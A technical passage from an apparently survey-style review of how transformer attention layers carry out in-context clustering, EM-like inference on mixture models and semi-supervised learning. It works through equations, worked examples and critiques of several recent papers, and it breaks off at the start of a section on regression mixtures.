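$$\tfrac14\sin^2(2\theta)+\sigma^2+\sigma^4$$

Noise only adds a constant to the penalty, so at any noise level the centres have the lowest penalty and the pair at 45 degrees has the highest. The penalty averages products of four coordinates, which makes it a fourth moment, and it determines what the second moment cannot, much as the third moment does in the spectral method. Squaring still removes the sign, which the paper suggests recovering afterwards by comparing likelihoods.

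The penalty relies on the centres being perpendicular. Without noise, it is zero when each head is perpendicular to the other head's centre, but such a head points at its own centre only if the centres are perpendicular. The paper shows only that, for noiseless data, the best solutions approach the centres as $\rho$ goes to zero. There is no proof that gradient descent with the penalty succeeds from a random start.

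The main experiments use 30 points per input in five dimensions. The table gives the combined distance of the two vectors from the true centres, after matching vectors to centres and choosing signs to minimise that distance. A pair in the right plane but rotated away from the centres would score at most 1.08.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Separation | Start | Penalty $\rho$ | Distance from the centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
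| 0 | no overlap | random | none | large: each vector mixes both centres |
| 0 | no overlap | random | about 0.1 | below $10^{-14}$ |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | special | none | about 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | random | 0.2 | about 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.4 | special | none | about 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | random | 0.2 | about 0.1 |

The first row matches the rotation argument's prediction. The penalty compensates for not knowing the centres, but too large a $\rho$ overrides the original loss and pulls the vectors away from the centres again, especially with more noise. In 100 dimensions, the error per coordinate was on the order of 0.01, which gives a combined distance of about 0.1. For two random unit vectors, that distance would be about 1.9.

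These runs take a lot of data. Ten thousand steps with 256 inputs each use about 77 million points, all from one mixture.

In an appendix, Maulen-Soto and colleagues try softmax heads. For a point from the wrong cluster, a softmax head returns the average of all the points instead of zero, a problem that He and colleagues removed with a second head. Maulen-Soto and colleagues instead subtract a learned multiple of the average and train with a different penalty, which also fixes the signs. The heads found the centres at $\sigma=0.3$ but did worse at $\sigma=1$ and in higher dimensions.

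Training stores the centres in the layer's weights, so a new mixture needs new training. If the next input came from a mixture whose centres were perpendicular to the learned plane, $Px$ would average to zero and the layer would return only noise. The theorems are therefore about ordinary learning from a training set rather than in-context learning.

### Centres that change with every input

In the last part of the paper, each input has its own pair of perpendicular unit centres in random directions. Two fixed vectors cannot follow them, so Maulen-Soto and colleagues increase the number of heads to $d$, the dimension of the data, and make their vectors perpendicular. $P$ is then the identity whichever vectors one picks, and there is nothing left to train:

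$$T_{\text{ctx}}(x)=2\lambda\,\hat M x$$

The layer multiplies every point by the sample second-moment matrix. For a long input this matrix approaches

$$M=\sigma^2I+\tfrac12\big(\mu_0^\star\mu_0^{\star\top}+\mu_1^\star\mu_1^{\star\top}\big)$$

which stretches vectors by $\sigma^2+\tfrac12$ within the plane of the centres and by $\sigma^2$ outside it. With $\lambda=1/(1+2\sigma^2)$, the part of a point inside the plane comes through unchanged, and the part outside shrinks by a factor of $2\sigma^2/(1+2\sigma^2)$. That factor is 0.15 at $\sigma=0.3$ and 0.67 at $\sigma=1$. In effect the layer applies one step of the power method to every point at once.

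This filters out noise but does not assign points to clusters. All the points in an input go through the same linear map, so a point halfway between the centres stays halfway. The layer leaves the noise along the line between the centres unchanged, and that noise causes the wrong assignments. At $\sigma=1$, the best possible rule mislabels 24 per cent of the points both before and after the layer. Less noise in the other directions could still help a method such as k-means find the clusters.

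Maulen-Soto and colleagues call the operation "approximate in-context quantization", where quantization means replacing each point with its centre. They point out that the outputs for a cluster average to its true centre. The formula above agrees, but the raw points have that property too. What changes is the variance around the centre, which falls from $d\sigma^2$ to

$$2\sigma^2+(d-2)\,\sigma^2\Big(\frac{2\sigma^2}{1+2\sigma^2}\Big)^2$$

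The layer keeps the noise in the two directions of the plane, which gives the first term, and shrinks the noise in the other $d-2$ directions, which gives the second.

Their other argument is about the loss. With the best $\lambda$ and an infinitely long input, the untrained layer has the error

$$\frac{(d-2)\,\sigma^2 s}{s^3+4(d-2)\,\sigma^6}$$

where $s=1+2\sigma^2$. This also follows from the second-moment matrix. The paper compares this with a perfect quantizer, which knows every label and returns the true centre, and with the two-head layer given the true centres. In five dimensions the values are:

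| Noise $\sigma$ | Separation | Perfect quantizer, $d\sigma^2$ | Two heads with true centres, $\sigma^2(d-2)$ | Untrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 5 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 45 | 27 | 0.03 |

Maulen-Soto and colleagues find it surprising that a layer with no parameters beats the perfect quantizer. For the two-head layer, they acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair and attribute part of the advantage to averaging over many points. A simpler explanation is that a layer can lower this loss by reproducing a point's noise. The two-head layer projects each point onto the plane, so it reproduces the noise in two directions, which is why its error is lower by exactly $2\sigma^2$. The untrained layer has its lowest error in the table at $\sigma=3$, where the clusters are practically invisible. $M$ is then close to a multiple of the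 identity and the layer nearly copies its input, so a low value of this loss is poor evidence of clustering.

With short inputs, the copying is more direct because each point also appears in its own sum. For 30 points in 100 dimensions at $\sigma=1$, the paper's formula for the average output implies that about 70 per cent of that output comes from the point's own term.

### Softmax attention and mean-shift

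Replacing linear attention with softmax gives an untrained layer that does treat the clusters differently. It resembles mean-shift, a classical clustering method that repeatedly moves each point to a weighted average of the points around it:

$$x\leftarrow\frac{\sum_j e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}x_j}{\sum_j e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means a narrower neighbourhood. *FLSL* (2023), a paper on self-supervised learning from images, identifies this update with softmax attention whose query, key and value matrices are the identity. As with the responsibilities, expanding the square leaves an inner product and a length term, here $\beta x^\top x_j-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert x_j\rVert^2$. Ordinary attention has only the inner product, so it matches the update when all the points have the same length. Otherwise, attention gives long vectors extra weight.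 *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) makes the comparison for attention that scores by distance, which needs no condition on length.

On infinitely many points from a Gaussian mixture, one mean-shift step works out to

$$x\leftarrow\frac{\beta\sigma^2x+\sum_k r_k(x)\,\mu_k}{1+\beta\sigma^2}$$

where $r_k(x)$ is the responsibility of component $k$, computed as if the noise variance were $\sigma^2+1/\beta$. Take two equally weighted clusters at $-2$ and $2$ with $\sigma=\beta=1$. A point at $0.5$ has responsibilities of 0.27 and 0.73 and moves to 0.71, towards the right-hand centre. A point at $-0.5$ moves the same distance the other way. The linear layer has no such pull towards the nearer centre. Mean-shift also doesn't need to know $K$, but the user has to choose $\beta$ instead.

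Gabet and colleagues add skip connections to a single softmax layer that reads the cluster centres from its input. They construct one set of weights that computes the optimal denoiser for any two-component mixture whose means have equal length, whatever the mixing weights. The layer's weights depend only on the variances of the clusters and the added noise, which must stay the same across tasks. This expressivity result assumes infinitely long inputs, and how training might find these weights is still open.

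### Tokens that draw together across layers

If one such layer pulls points towards a centre, a deep stack of them might gather the tokens into clusters. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as particles that move from layer to layer under the same fixed weights, and analyses mathematically where they end up as depth goes to infinity. The tokens tend to cluster around limiting objects whose locations depend on the initial tokens and whose type depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) considers unnormalised attention alongside softmax attention.

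Attention can cluster tokens that don't come from a mixture, so this isn't necessarily clustering in the statistical sense. Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, ran mean-shift-like attention on 5,000 tokens from a single Gaussian. When $\beta$ was too large, the tokens formed clusters prematurely. The number of groups therefore depends on the width of the neighbourhood as well as on the data.

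The opposite error, merging two clusters into one, also occurs. Gabet and colleagues studied the effect of repeatedly applying the optimal denoiser to points scattered around two equally likely centres. If the centres are at most two noise standard deviations apart, every point ends up at the midpoint. Above that threshold, almost every point goes to one of two limits. The threshold is also where the density of the noisy points changes from one peak to two, and repeated denoising moves points towards higher density. At a separation of 1.5 standard deviations, a large enough sample still determines the two means, but this process merges them. Even above the threshold, the limits can fall short of the true centres. At a separation of 2.4, they lie only 83 per cent of the way there from the midpoint.

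Smart and colleagues also show that depth matters when attention layers are used to remove noise of variance $\sigma^2$ from tokens. Each layer moves every token a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its local average, and the right number of layers is about $\beta\sigma^2/2\eta$. With $\beta=20$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, that is 25 layers. If the clean data have a variance of 1, the noisy tokens start at 1.25 and return to about 1 after 25 layers. By their equation for this case, 125 layers would remove about 90 per cent of the variance, most of it real differences between the points. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that clusters form at infinite depth, which is far beyond the useful stopping point.

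At the right depth, Smart and colleagues use the refined tokens as an approximation to the clean distribution. To get the final estimate, they take each original noisy token as a query and average the refined tokens, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced the query. This step requires a long skip connection to keep the original token available. In experiments on a mixture of two Gaussians, the error approached the Bayes optimum as the depth and the number of tokens grew. Their recovery theorem covers distributions that meet certain technical conditions, which they verify only for a single Gaussian.

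## Learning hidden mixture weights from next-token prediction

In D'Angelo and Flammarion's mixture problem, small transformers read a sequence of symbols and predict the next one, the same kind of objective used to train language models. Good predictions depend on mixing weights that differ between sequences, but the transformers are never trained to output those weights.

### Which earlier symbol matters

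The sequences come from a mixture of transition distributions, a model that Adrian Raftery proposed in 1985. Before each new symbol, a hidden variable picks one of the last $m$ positions. The symbol at that position sets the probabilities for the new one through a transition matrix $\pi$, whose entry $\pi(a,b)$ is the probability that $b$ follows $a$. The distance back to the chosen position is the lag, and the mixing weight $\lambda_g$ is the probability of choosing lag $g$. Since nobody sees the choice, the probability of the next symbol is an average over lags:

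$$P(y_t\mid\text{past})=\sum_{g=1}^{m}\lambda_g\,\pi(y_{t-g},y_t)$$

All sequences share one matrix $\pi$, but each has its own $m$ weights, drawn uniformly from all possible sets. With five symbols and four lags, the model has 23 free parameters, compared with 2,500 for a model in which the next symbol can depend on the last four in any way.

For a small example, take the letters A and B and two lags. A new letter copies the chosen earlier letter with probability 0.9 and is the other letter with probability 0.1. Suppose the sequence is ABABAAB. The first two letters have too little history, so the likelihood covers the other five:

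| Position | Letter | Probability if lag 1 governs | Probability if lag 2 governs | Responsibility of lag 2, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the weights are 0.8 on lag 1 and 0.2 on lag 2, the letters at positions 3 to 5 each have probability $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.26$, the letter at position 6 has 0.74, and the letter at position 7 has 0.1. The likelihood is the product, about 0.0013. Swapping the two weights gives $0.74^3\times0.26\times0.1\approx0.0105$, about eight times as high. The last letter doesn't distinguish between the two weightings, because the two letters before it were both A. The likelihood is highest when lag 2 has a weight of 0.8125.

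This problem is easier than clustering in two ways. When $\pi$ is known, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so it has no bad local maxima and equal weights are a safe starting point. The lags also have a natural order, so their numbering isn't arbitrary.

### EM and mirror descent

An ordinary gradient step can make a probability negative or leave the total different from 1. Mirror descent is a family of gradient methods that replace the usual squared distance with one suited to the constraints. For probabilities the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. If $G_g$ is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\lambda_g$, the update becomes

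$$\lambda_g\leftarrow\frac{\lambda_g\,e^{\eta G_g}}{\sum_h\lambda_h\,e^{\eta G_h}},\qquad G_g=\sum_t\frac{\pi(y_{t-g},y_t)}{\sum_h\lambda_h\,\pi(y_{t-h},y_t)}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each weight is multiplied by an exponential of its gradient, and then all of them are rescaled to sum to 1.

EM uses the same gradient. The product $\lambda_gG_g$ is the total responsibility of lag $g$, so EM's new weight, the average responsibility over $N$ predicted symbols, is

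$$\lambda_g\leftarrow\lambda_g\,\frac{G_g}{N}$$

EM therefore multiplies each weight by the gradient, while mirror descent multiplies it by the gradient's exponential. The ratios $G_g/N$ average 1 under the current weights, and $e^{x-1}$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is near 1. With $\eta=1/N$, the two updates are nearly the same as long as no lag's ratio is far from 1.

In the example, the gradients at equal weights are 3.4 for lag 1 and 6.6 for lag 2. The table shows the weights after one gradient step and the resulting prediction for the eighth letter.

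| Estimate | Weight on lag 2 | Probability that the next letter is A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| One EM step | 0.660 | 0.63 |
| One mirror-descent step, $\eta=1/5$ | 0.655 | 0.62 |
| One mirror-descent step, $\eta=1/3$ | 0.744 | 0.70 |
| Bayesian posterior mean | 0.679 | 0.64 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.813 | 0.75 |

### One step in three attention layers

D'Angelo and Flammarion construct a transformer that carries out exactly one mirror-descent step from equal weights. It has three attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. Each layer appends its output to the token instead of adding it, which keeps the intermediate results separate. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models.

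The first layer computes responsibilities. Token $i$ scores an earlier token $j$ with $\log\pi(y_j,y_i)$, plus a large bonus if $j$ is one of the last $m$ positions. The softmax undoes the logarithm and divides by the total, so the attention weight on lag $g$ is

$$\gamma_i(g)=\frac{\pi(y_{i-g},y_i)}{\sum_{h=1}^{m}\pi(y_{i-h},y_i)}$$

In the example, token 6 puts 0.9 of its attention on token 5 and 0.1 on token 4. The layer adds a lag marker to each value it reads, so the token ends up with each lag's responsibility in a separate slot.

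In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tokens from position $m+1$ onwards. This averages their responsibilities and gives $(0.34,\,0.66)$.

In the third layer, the last token attends to the most recent $m$ tokens, including itself, since its own symbol is at lag 1 from the one to be predicted. The score for lag $g$ is the average responsibility $\bar\gamma(g)$ times a learned number $\beta$, and the resulting attention weights are the estimated mixing weights:

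$$\tilde\lambda_g=\frac{e^{\beta\bar\gamma(g)}}{\sum_he^{\beta\bar\gamma(h)}},\qquad\beta=\eta\,mN$$

For $\beta=2$, which corresponds to $\eta=1/5$, the weights are 0.345 and 0.655. The output matrix contains a second copy of $\pi$ and turns the weighted symbols into a prediction of $0.345\times0.1+0.655\times0.9\approx0.62$ for the letter A.

The construction also shows why mirror descent suits this architecture better than EM. To perform an EM step, the third layer would need attention weights equal to the average responsibilities, so its scores would have to be the logarithms of those averages. The EM construction of Chen and colleagues computes such logarithms in its feed-forward networks. Without those networks, the softmax exponentiates the responsibilities directly, which gives a mirror-descent step.

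### How close one step comes to the optimum

The best possible prediction has the same form, but with $\lambda_g$ replaced by its posterior mean given the sequence. D'Angelo and Flammarion show that for a uniform prior this mean is

$$\hat\lambda_g=\frac{1+\mathbb E[k_g\mid y]}{m+N}$$

where $k_g$ is the number of symbols that lag $g$ governed. In the example the expected count for lag 2 is 3.75, so its weight is $4.75/7=0.679$. A direct calculation of the expected count sums over every possible assignment of lags to symbols. With four lags and 64 symbols there are about $10^{36}$ of these, so they approximate the answer by random sampling.

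When the evidence barely favours any lag over the others, a mirror-descent step with $\eta=1/(m+1)$ agrees with the posterior mean to first order. The proof replaces the log-likelihood with its linear approximation at equal weights. This approximation is already inaccurate with only five letters. In the example, $\eta=1/3$ gives 0.744, which is 0.065 above the true posterior mean.

The gradient grows with the length of the sequence, so a fixed step size would eventually put almost all the weight on one lag. A second theorem bounds the curvature of the log-likelihood and suggests a step size proportional to $1/N$, which makes $\beta$ constant. The theorem is less useful for choosing the value of $\beta$, because it guarantees stability only for $\beta\le1/m$. With two lags, a step that small would move the example's weight from 0.5 to just 0.54.

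No constant $\beta$ makes one step accurate for every set of weights, however long the sequence. In the two-letter model one can calculate what the average responsibilities approach as the length goes to infinity:

| True weight on lag 2 | One EM step | One mirror-descent step, $\beta=13$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

EM's estimate barely moves because most letters in a long sequence follow two identical letters and so carry no information about the lag. Mirror descent can compensate with a larger step size learned in training, but the step size that suits a true weight of 0.80 leaves a large error at 0.20. The posterior mean would converge to the true weight in every row.

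More steps help with long sequences because each one recomputes the responsibilities under better weights. Too many steps lead to the maximum-likelihood estimate, which predicts worse than the posterior mean when data are limited. In the seven-letter example, a second step with $\eta=1/5$ already reaches 0.728, which is further from the posterior mean than the first step's result. D'Angelo and Flammarion propose that stopping early acts like a penalty on uneven weights, and they show that a suitable amount of this penalty performs about as well as the Bayesian predictor.

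### What the trained networks learned

An earlier paper, *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, tested transformers on a mixture of linear regressions. The optimal predictor for this problem gives exponential weights to a finite set of candidate parameters, and the trained transformers' predictions were usually close to the optimal ones. D'Angelo and Flammarion object that this work did not uncover how a transformer infers the weights, so they also examined the internals of their own networks.

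They trained two kinds of three-layer network. One had the same structure as the construction, and the other was a standard transformer with separate query, key and value matrices and tokens of width 32. The alphabet had five symbols, the number of lags was 3, 4 or 5, and the sequences were between 64 and 1,984 symbols long. Training took 500,000 steps with 128 new sequences each, or 64 million sequences, which matches the number of tasks used to train TGMM. The loss was the squared difference between the network's output and the symbol that came next, so neither the mixing weights nor the transition matrix was a target.

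Both kinds of network predicted about as well as the hand-built one at every length. For short sequences all of them were close to the Bayesian predictor, and for long ones they fell behind it, as the calculation above would suggest. This agreement is good evidence, though the hand-built network had some help, because D'Angelo and Flammarion chose its $\beta$ separately for each length. (They give the search range as $10^{-5}$ to $0.1$, which cannot be right for the formula above. At $\beta=0.1$ no weight could exceed another by more than about 10 per cent.)

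The attention patterns support the same conclusion. In sequences of 64 symbols with four lags, the high and low attention weights of both trained networks fall in nearly the same places as in the construction across all three layers. The first layer shows the expected diagonal bands, with attention confined to the last $m$ positions. The comparison is visual, without a numerical score.

The learned transition matrices do come with numbers. If the first layer follows the construction, a softmax of its score matrix should reproduce $\pi$. D'Angelo and Flammarion print thirteen such comparisons and give the average KL divergence between the rows of the two matrices:

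| Number of lags | Sequence lengths | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 to 640 | 0.019 to 0.033 |
| 3 | 768 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 192 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 128 to 640 | 0.029 to 0.067 |
| 5 | 768 | 0.099 |

A matrix with 0.2 in every entry would score about 0.17. Most of the networks therefore recovered the matrix well, but the two trained on 768 symbols recovered much less of it. In the 768-symbol network with five lags, the fourth row came out as (0.20, 0.17, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22) instead of the correct (0.37, 0.07, 0.02, 0.23, 0.31). The network trained on 384 symbols had (0.33, 0.06, 0.00, 0.26, 0.35).

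Some mismatch is to be expected even from a network that computes perfect responsibilities, because multiplying a column of $\pi$ by a constant changes the rows after normalisation but not the responsibilities, where the constant cancels. The test is therefore stricter than the task, and it is also narrow because all thirteen comparisons use the same true matrix.

To study depth, D'Angelo and Flammarion trained five-layer networks and compared them with several steps of mirror descent. Averaged over three training runs, the networks' error closely followed that of two steps. On longer sequences the runs varied, and some did better than two steps. They stress that similar performance does not show that the network runs two steps. They have no construction for several steps, and they suggest that a deeper network may reuse the responsibilities from its early layers.

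The evidence for one step is stronger because predictions, attention and learned weights all agree. In one version of the abstract, trained transformers "converge to this solution", but in the published version they "learn solutions consistent with our theory". The published wording fits the results better, especially given the two poorly recovered matrices.

### How near this is to language modelling

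These networks have a training objective closer to a language model's than any others examined so far. Unlike TGMM and the networks of He and colleagues, they learn without being shown the hidden quantities, and they estimate the mixing weights only because doing so improves their predictions.

The training still differs from language modelling in two ways. First, the loss covers only the last symbol, whereas a language model learns from its prediction at every position. D'Angelo and Flammarion chose this because the network can store only one value of $\beta$, and no single value suits both short and long histories. Second, they use squared error instead of cross-entropy. Language models turn their outputs into probabilities with a final softmax, but the constructed network already outputs probabilities, which another softmax would distort. A feed-forward network could prevent this by taking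 logarithms before the softmax, but they omitted it to keep the network interpretable and left combining feed-forward networks with cross-entropy to future work.

The larger difference from clustering is that all sequences share the same transition matrix. The network can therefore store the matrix in its weights and infer only the $m$ mixing weights from the input. The equivalent for a Gaussian mixture would be to fix the component means for all tasks and estimate only how common each component is. The construction would fail on a sequence with a new transition matrix, because the first layer would compute the wrong responsibilities. D'Angelo and Flammarion consider the shared matrix realistic. In their view, a language model plausibly stores simple statistics about which words follow which, and infers from the context how much each earlier word matters.

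This model does not fully capture their motivating example. To finish a sentence about a dog that saw a bird, threw a ball and then ran to do something, a reader gives weight to "dog" and "ball" and ignores "bird", depending on the words and their roles. In a mixture of transition distributions, the weights depend only on distance and stay the same throughout the sequence. If lag 2 has a weight of 0.8, the symbol two places back has that influence whatever it is. The synthetic task therefore tests whether a network can infer fixed weights from many repetitions, not whether it can judge relevance from a single occurrence, as the example requires.

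## Using unlabelled examples alongside labelled ones

In many practical problems, only a few points have labels. Even a few labels help with clustering in two ways. They name the components, and the average of the labelled points in each component gives a starting guess for its centre. In *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked when a transformer also benefits from the unlabelled points in the same prompt.

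Their data come from two equally likely clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The vector $\mu$ has length 1 and a new random direction in each prompt. Each point has a true label of $1$ or $-1$, which appears in the prompt with probability $p$ and is otherwise replaced with 0. The model must predict the label of one more point, $x$.

### Why one layer gains nothing

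Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ points in the prompt, and $y$ the list of labels shown. A single layer of linear attention followed by a linear readout can compute only functions of the form

$$f(x)=x^\top W X^\top y+x^\top\big(VX^\top X\,h+m\,w\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of labelled points and training determines $W$, $V$, $h$ and $w$. The product $X^\top y$ is the sum of all $y_ix_i$, so a point with a label of 0 adds nothing to it.

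Unlabelled points enter the second term through $X^\top X$, but swapping $\mu$ and $-\mu$ leaves the distribution of $X^\top X$ unchanged, so this matrix carries no information about which side is class 1. Neither does the vector $h$, which is the same for every prompt. Averaged over tasks, the second term is therefore uncorrelated with the correct answer and only adds to the squared-error loss, so the best layer sets it to zero.

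Li and colleagues prove that the best $W$ is a multiple of the identity, so the prediction is the sign of $x^\top\sum_i y_ix_i$. This is the best supervised rule for the problem, so a single layer is enough when every point has a label.

### What the next layer adds

A second layer helps because the first can fill in the missing labels. One construction leaves the points alone and updates the labels:

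$$y_i\leftarrow y_i+c\,x_i^\top\sum_j y_jx_j$$

With a positive $c$, an unlabelled point gets a positive pseudo-label if it lies on the same side as the supervised estimate, and a negative one otherwise. When the next layer forms the sum of $y_ix_i$ again, every point contributes, and the result is $X^\top y+c\,X^\top X\,X^\top y$. Repeating this gives estimates of the form

$$\hat\mu=\sum_{k\ge0}a_k\,(X^\top X)^kX^\top y$$

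Multiplying repeatedly by $X^\top X$ is the power method again, started from the labelled average instead of a random vector. For a large prompt with unit noise, $X^\top X/n$ is close to $\mu\mu^\top+I$. If $\mu$ has length 2, the separation is 4 and each multiplication favours the direction of $\mu$ fivefold, as in the PCA example. In ten dimensions, a typical labelled point is 2 from the origin along $\mu$ and 3 across it. Starting from that one point, multiplication has the following effect:

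| Multiplications by $X^\top X/n$ | Along $\mu$ | Across $\mu$ | Angle to $\mu$ | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 56° | 13% |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 17° | 2.8% |
| 2 | 50 | 3 | 3° | 2.3% |

No method can do better than 2.3 per cent at this separation.

If the noise level is the same in all tasks, a negative $c$ can work better. With $c=-1/(n\sigma^2)$, the noise cancels and only a multiple of $\mu\mu^\top$ remains, so two layers find the exact line through the centres when the prompt is infinitely long.

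The labels are still needed to choose a direction along that line. If the labelled average falls on the wrong side, multiplication turns the estimate towards $-\mu$ and nearly every prediction is wrong. For $\mu$ of length 1 and unlimited unlabelled points, Li and colleagues give the resulting error as

$$Q(1/\sigma)+Q(\sqrt m/\sigma)-2\,Q(1/\sigma)\,Q(\sqrt m/\sigma)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term is the unavoidable error, and $Q(\sqrt m/\sigma)$ is the chance of picking the wrong direction. In ten dimensions with $\sigma=1$, their formulas give these error rates:

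| Labelled points | One layer | Two or more layers, unlimited unlabelled points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 27% |
| 4 | 30% | 17% |
| 10 | 24% | 16% |

The unavoidable error is 16 per cent here, so ten labels are practically enough to choose the direction.

### Depth, and the resemblance to EM

A different construction updates the points and keeps the labels fixed. Each layer replaces $X$ with $XX^\top X$, which triples the power, so five layers can reach $(X^\top X)^{80}$. Combining the two kinds of update raises the highest power to 120, but at most ten adjustable numbers determine all 121 coefficients. A single layer applied repeatedly, with the same $c$ each time, can also carry out the label updates.

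High powers may not help when there are few points, because they pick out the leading eigenvector of the sample, which may be far from $\mu$. Li and colleagues therefore compare their networks with a weighted average of the supervised estimate and the same estimate multiplied by $(X^\top X/n-\sigma^2I)^k$. The best weight on the supervised estimate falls as the number of unlabelled points grows.

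They also describe the label updates as similar to EM, though not equivalent. For this mixture, if the current estimate is $\mu$, EM's expected label for a point $x$ is $\tanh(\mu^\top x/\sigma^2)$, which is close to $\mu^\top x/\sigma^2$ when that number is small. Linear attention uses $\mu^\top x/\sigma^2$ for every point, which gives distant points too much weight. For example, with $\mu$ of length 2 and unit noise, a point 4 units from the origin in the direction of $\mu$ gets a pseudo-label of 8, where EM would give it almost exactly 1.

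### Results on synthetic clusters

In their experiments, Li and colleagues trained networks on ten-dimensional data with $\sigma=1$, which puts the clusters two standard deviations apart. With about ten labelled points per prompt, the one-layer network's accuracy stayed flat as the total number of points grew to about 10,000. The two-layer and five-layer networks improved, with most of the gain coming from the second layer, and at 10,000 points both closely matched the formula for unlimited data.

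The result reported for each setting is from the network with the highest test accuracy out of ten trained, so a typical run may do worse.

They also compared architectures on prompts of 50 points. Softmax attention did worse than linear attention with one layer and no better with five. The simplest softmax version predicts a positively weighted average of the labels, so unlabelled points affect only the normalising total and cannot change the prediction's sign. A full five-layer transformer, with softmax, feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, was the most accurate, so the linear networks' polynomial estimators are not optimal for this problem.

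The theory for finite prompts is less informative about scarce labels because it requires at least $8d\sigma^2$ labelled points, which is 80 in these experiments. With that many labels, one layer already has an error of about 17 per cent, and unlabelled points can lower it by only about one percentage point.

### Pseudo-labels for real tables

To test repeated labelling on real data, Li and colleagues used TabPFN-v2, a pre-trained transformer that reads labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of others. They gave it 10 labelled rows and had it predict soft labels for 10 unlabelled ones. They then put all 20 rows in the prompt, using the predictions as labels for the unlabelled rows, had the model predict those labels again, and repeated this up to five times. The procedure keeps the round with the most confident predicted labels.

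Average accuracy across 17 two-class data sets rose from 68.8 to 73.2 per cent. The first two rounds accounted for 3.5 points of the 4.4-point gain. Accuracy rose on 15 data sets and fell slightly on the other two.

The averages look less convincing after splitting the data sets by class balance. In six of them, the larger class has at most 1.25 times as many rows as the smaller one. In the other eleven it has at least 1.96 times as many. From the published accuracies and class ratios, one can also work out how well a rule that always picks the larger class would do:

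| Data sets | Labelled rows only | After five rounds | Always the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six roughly balanced | 62.5% | 63.9% | 51.3% |
| Eleven unbalanced | 72.3% | 78.3% | 82.1% |

On all eleven unbalanced data sets, accuracy after five rounds is still lower than always picking the larger class would give. The largest gain, from 79.7 to 92.8 per cent, is on a data set where that rule would score 94.6. A model could produce such gains by predicting the common class more often, without learning anything about how the two classes differ. Accuracy within each class would show whether this happened. A balanced data set on which accuracy rose from 71.3 to 77.1 per cent is better evidence of learning, but the average gain on the six balanced data sets was only 1.4 points.

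### Labels as the starting guess for EM

In *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, Liu and Yang (2026) use softmax attention and allow any number of classes. Their four-layer transformer makes several passes over the input, appending its current estimates of the class means as new tokens after each pass. They call this chain-of-thought prompting, although the intermediate steps are vectors rather than text.

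The first layer computes responsibilities for the unlabelled points, with a bonus that favours the most recent estimates over the older ones still in the input. The second and third layers take a gradient step in place of EM's full M-step:

$$\hat\mu_k\leftarrow\hat\mu_k-\frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{j}r_{jk}\,(\hat\mu_k-x_j)$$

where $M$ is the number of unlabelled points and $\eta$ shrinks from pass to pass. The fourth layer acts only in the first pass, when it computes a starting mean for each class from the labelled points. This construction therefore produces its own starting guess, which the constructions for EM and Lloyd's algorithm had to take from another method.

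The starting formula is crude when labels are scarce. It divides the sum of a class's labelled points by their expected number, $N/C$ for $N$ labels and $C$ classes, instead of their actual number. Liu and Yang's experiments use five labels and three classes, so the estimate for a class with one labelled point starts at 0.6 times that point. In 38 per cent of prompts, at least one class has no labelled point, so the formula has no information specific to that class.

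Given enough data and passes, Liu and Yang bound the total squared error of the means by a constant times $\log(1/\epsilon)/(N+M^{1/4})$, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The bound falls very slowly as the number of unlabelled points, $M$, grows. With ten labels, it takes 10,000 unlabelled points to halve it. The fourth root is probably an artifact of the proof, because with a good starting estimate and well-separated clusters, an unlabelled point should reduce the error nearly as much as a labelled one.

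They also prove that training finds part of this solution. During training, the network receives a reference algorithm's successive estimates and learns to reproduce the responsibilities at each step. Only the first layer is trainable, while the other three keep their hand-built weights. The trainable layer's main matrix converges to the inverse of the noise covariance. Since the noise has the same variance in every direction, the layer essentially has to learn only the noise level.

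In the experiments, the class means were drawn from a standard normal distribution in three dimensions, which typically puts them two to three noise standard deviations apart. Going from 1 to 10 to 20 unlabelled points reduced the error in the means and improved the predictions, especially with less noise. According to Liu and Yang, the network also beat the best classifier that uses only the labelled points. That is direct evidence that the unlabelled points help, though the network was designed to run this algorithm.

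### When the outputs are known but the component is hidden

In a mixture of regressions, every example has an output, and the hidden variable is the rule that produced it. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, by Reese Pathak and colleagues, uses a fixed set of $m$ coefficient vectors $w_1,\dots,w_m$. Each prompt uses one of these vectors, $w$, for all its examples, so $y_i=w^\top x_i$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Recommendation is a similar problem when each user belongs to one of several groups and gives only a few ratings.

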